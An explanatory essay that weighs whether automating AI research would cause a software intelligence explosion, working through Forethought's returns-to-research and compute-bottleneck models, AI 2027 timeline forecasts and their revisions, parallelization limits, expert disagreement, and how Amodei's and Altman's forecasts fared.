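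Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show what happens when AI does all the work. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas are gone. Everything depends on how many more:

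| Doubling | AI researchers | If the work triples each time | If the work grows by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the first case, progress slows toward a halt. In the second, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so an infinite number of doublings would take only eight months in total. Real progress would hit physical limits before then, but it could go very far first. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before.

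To judge whether automating AI research would lead to an explosion or a fizzle, Forethought used estimates of the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. An explosion requires returns above 1. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

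These estimates measure research effort mainly by the number of researchers. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress may have come from running more and bigger experiments rather than from adding researchers. In that case, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimates imply.

A fizzle could also be fast at first. If returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

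### A hundred times the labor on the same chips

The most important objection to Forethought's argument is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Economists have a standard formula for how output depends on two inputs that can partly replace each other. For AI research, let *L* be research labor, *C* computing power for experiments and *Y* the pace of progress:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r)

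All three start at 1, today's level. The weight on labor, *a*, is 1/2 here, and *r* measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *r* = 1, labor and chips are interchangeable. At lower values, extra labor helps less and less unless the team also gets more chips.

Suppose AI systems give the sparse attention team 100 times as much research labor but no more chips. At *r* = −1, 100^r is 0.01. The average of 0.01 and 1 is 0.505, and raising that to the power −1 gives 1.98, so progress is only about twice as fast. At *r* = −0.25, 100^r is 0.316. Its average with 1 is 0.658, and raising that to the power −4 gives 5.3, so progress is about five times as fast.

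When *r* is negative, there is also a ceiling that no amount of labor can break through. With *a* = 1/2, the ceiling is 2^(−1/r):

| r | Pace with 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 5.3 | 16 |
| −0.15 | 6.8 | 102 |
| 0 | 10 | None |

At *r* = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law for a job that is half labor and half computing. Higher values of *r* allow for thinking to reduce the computing needed. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* suggests that AI systems could do this, for example, by choosing experiments that are more likely to yield useful results, making fewer mistakes that waste a run, and monitoring experiments in progress.

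The weight *a* matters just as much. If chips are already so scarce that extra researchers hardly help, *a* should be much lower than 1/2. At *r* = −0.25, multiplying labor by 100 speeds up progress by a factor of 46 if *a* is 0.9, but only 1.3 if *a* is 0.1.

### What value should r have?

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of *r* for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. One study of American manufacturing implies a value of about −0.4, which would limit AI software progress to about six times its current pace, no matter how many AI researchers a company had.

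Forethought thinks *r* is probably higher in AI research, between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that the economic studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, so using them to predict the effect of a millionfold increase in labor goes far beyond the data. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can also run a small version of an experiment first, something with no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

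Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments, not chips as such. If a new algorithm makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that those need more compute as the models grow. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even as the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell.

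This argument is a strong reply to the claim that researchers need near-full-size experiments. It is weaker as a forecast, because a company that had already made its small experiments as informative as possible would still run short of chips. Forethought itself gave only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

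In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *r* directly, using data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips got much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace labor with computing should respond by spending a larger share of its money on chips.

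Whitfill and Wu's result depended on what they counted. Economists report substitutability as an elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − *r*). When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so *r* was about 0.6. With *a* = 1/2, 100 times the labor would make progress 35 times as fast, and adding more labor would keep increasing the speed without limit. When they counted near-full-size experiments instead, σ was indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor would achieve nothing without extra chips.

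The study had only 27 data points. It also assumed, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one third as much computing power for research as for training. This evidence can't settle the question. Internal data on what happens when a laboratory gives a team more agents but no more chips would be far more informative.

### When human judgment runs short

The scarce input may be people's judgment rather than chips. In that case, *C* in the formula stands for that judgment and *L* for all the work AI systems do. If people can assess only so many results a week and nothing can replace their assessment, adding more AI work runs into the same kind of limit. At *r* = −1, 100 times as much AI work would again only double the pace.

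Unlike earlier tools, AI systems may learn to supply the judgment themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In this model, greater efficiency gets more AI work out of the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

By Amdahl's law, if people have to do a tenth of the work, AI can make the whole at most ten times as fast. Cheaper AI doesn't change that limit, but if AI learns to do half of that tenth, the limit doubles to 20. Older software tools mostly got more efficient within a fixed range of tasks, so a faster code generator still couldn't ask the payroll clerks about the Sunday night shift.

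OpenAI's data suggest that humans still do most of the work that requires judgment at the company. Its researchers used agents more for every kind of research task in August 2026 than in January, but OpenAI reported that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. That small share may reflect what researchers choose to hand over as well as what agents can do. A company may also reserve some decisions for people, such as whether to release a model, even after AI systems can make them well, and more capable AI won't remove that bottleneck.

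### AI 2027 and research taste

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated within about a year after coding is automated. In March 2027, the scenario has a "superhuman coder" that can do the work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and that is cheap enough to run many copies.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that once there is a superhuman coder, algorithms would improve five times as fast as with people alone. The next stage is a superhuman AI researcher, which also has the research taste to choose good experiments. The forecast gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has this ability. If it doesn't, people working without AI would need a median of four years to get from the first stage to the second, with an 80% range from 1.5 to 10 years. At five times the speed, four years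 of progress takes just under ten months.

The history of software tools gives a reason to question the factor of five. By Amdahl's law, faster coding alone could speed up research fivefold only if coding took at least 80% of research time. In Brooks's schedule for ordinary software, coding took a sixth of the time. Faster coding can also help in other ways, for instance by letting researchers try ideas that weren't worth the effort before, but that claim needs its own evidence.

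In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group expected less speedup before that stage.

In these models, research taste largely determines what happens after coding is automated. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, now estimated the best researchers' taste to be worth about four times the median researcher's. Lifland also raised the estimate of how fast AI's taste would improve, because early results from a forthcoming P-Zero Research evaluation put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts.

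That evaluation covered tasks with verifiable answers. When Epoch AI tried to automate its own research, newer models still struggled to identify the most important findings. AI may therefore learn to predict which of two experiments will succeed before it learns which questions are worth asking.

### How the forecasts have moved

The August update included a simple way to predict when coding would be fully automated. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimated that AI multiplied the productivity of coders at the leading companies by 2, and that the amount by which this multiplier exceeded 1 was doubling every five months. Full automation would correspond to a multiplier of about 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date would be around May 2028.

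The answer depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound for the current factor, based on METR's trial with programmers. From there, the same trend wouldn't reach 20 until about spring 2030. The growth rate came largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity, and such estimates had proved unreliable in METR's first trial.

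Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*:

| Date of forecast | What it was about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work | End of 2029 |
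| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The last change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

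They checked the new forecast in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, while extending employees' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched a speedup of 1.7, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a much smaller speedup in May 2026.

The methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In August, three methods also gave similar dates for the automation of coding, and Kokotajlo took that as some reason for confidence. The November forecast relies above all on METR's uncertain estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind it, as Salvaggio (2026) noted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know why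 their model had been wrong. Still, they changed their forecast in response to the right kind of evidence, a measurement of progress itself rather than an increase in the code AI was writing.

### A million researchers at once

Full automation could give a laboratory the equivalent of millions of researchers, but they might duplicate one another's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, compared research with manufacturing. A factory with twice the inputs can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have.

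Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different tasks and combine the results. Many tasks also can't start until others finish. If the sparse attention team needs the result of one experiment to design the next, a million researchers can't run both at the same time. Trammell's own example was that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

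Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to coordinate with. AI systems avoid some of this, since a new copy of a model starts with the same knowledge as the others, and the agents that rewrote Bun could share a guide. But unlike Bun, which was already divided into files, a research program has no ready-made pieces.

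Standard models of the feedback loop assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell added a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. The outcome then depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, there is an explosion, as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or research may settle at a faster but steady rate.

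Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so the argument makes forecasts less certain without showing that they are wrong. Trammell suggested giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time to see when extra agents stop helping. He also noted that AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by getting smarter instead of more numerous.

Training time is a simpler limit. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. If each generation of AI needed a full three-month run before it could help build the next, there could be at most four generations a year. Laboratories can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

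### Why experts still disagree

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, brought together experts from AI companies, government and universities in July 2025. Some expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, described four pictures of the future that the participants had in mind:

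| Picture | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the work, and each gain speeds up the next |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but improvements get too hard to find |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks stay with people and limit the whole |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't do yet |

The older tools fit the last two pictures best. The expanding pie is the more interesting of the two because it allows very fast progress while people remain central to the work. When spreadsheet software made calculation easy, offices built far more spreadsheets and then had to check and maintain them. At Anthropic, faster coding has made human review a bottleneck.

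Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the argument, because each side can explain away evidence for the other. An optimist about progress can blame AI's failure at a task on poor software around the model, and a skeptic can say that a task AI has mastered was unusually easy to describe and check. Both replies are sometimes right, but they are easier to test when people make them in advance, by naming a task that AI won't be able to do by a certain date.

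Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the slower view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming independent actors. They later argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a middle ground between this view and AI 2027 is hard to find.

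Narayanan applied the argument to AI research after Anthropic published its figures on automation. He argued that people can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it, and can automate many tasks without automating the whole process or speeding up progress. His main precedent is the recent history of software. Many companies now have AI write almost all their code, but they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in research, where people will do the work between the tasks, which is hard to describe but still necessary.

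Narayanan also warned that research can look more productive without making more progress. If all laboratories rely on similar AI models, researchers in different laboratories may come up with more similar ideas. Researchers often learn only years later which results mattered, so a laboratory might keep raising its test scores without noticing that it had stopped finding new directions.

This is the modern argument closest to the history of CASE tools and model-driven engineering, and it should be a forecaster's starting point. But METR's estimate is direct evidence against its strongest version, because METR measured faster improvement in the models themselves. Narayanan could reply that METR's evidence is mostly test scores, which is a fair point about what to measure next. Research also differs from selling software, because a company can use a better training method without waiting for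 customers to want it.

In a 2026 keynote to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance through AI that improves itself. He therefore disagrees with the AI 2027 forecasters partly about whether that break is coming.

### Scoring two forecasts

Forecasts with dates can be checked. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all code within a year. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, though he expected AI to take over that work eventually.

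He was wrong about the timing, even for his own company. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It was above 90% that September, so the change took up to 18 months instead of three to six. But a forecaster who had expected the share to stay in single digits would have been much further off. James Martin's 1982 forecast that users would build their own applications was also partly right, since users built a great many but programmers stayed in demand.

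The second forecast came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In October 2025, he called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics.

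| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | Missed, but true at Anthropic by September 2026 |
| AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 | End of 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% |

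*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is the source for the last row, and in it Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work. Forecasts about AI's abilities have therefore tended to be too early, but by months or a few years rather than the decades that people waited for automatic programming.

OpenAI's success is harder to judge because "intern-level" can mean many things. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, but under a stricter one the result might not have counted as a success. The test for March 2028 would be fairer if outside judges agreed beforehand on what an AI researcher must do.

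### Writing the code and speeding up the research

Amodei forecast the share of code that AI would write, and Altman forecast the tasks a system would be able to do. Neither forecast how fast research would go, so both could be right even if AI progress stayed at its old pace. Google DeepMind reported in October that progress had stayed at that pace, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

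Counting the agents' hours doesn't solve the problem. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total research labor would be 4.1 times the human labor alone. With the number of chips unchanged, the formula then gives a pace 1.6 times as fast at *r* = −1 and 1.9 times as fast at *r* = −0.25. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach contributes much less than this calculation assumes. The calculation also leaves out that OpenAI had many more chips than before.

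A forecast about the pace of research needs a measure of results. Toner and colleagues suggested tracking how much computing power a laboratory needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Between 2012 and 2023, that amount halved about every eight months for language models, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Forethought used. If it started to halve every four months, algorithms would be improving twice as fast, whether people or AI wrote the code. Extra chips or staff could also cause that speedup, so a forecaster would also need to know how many experiments the laboratory ran and how many people worked on them.
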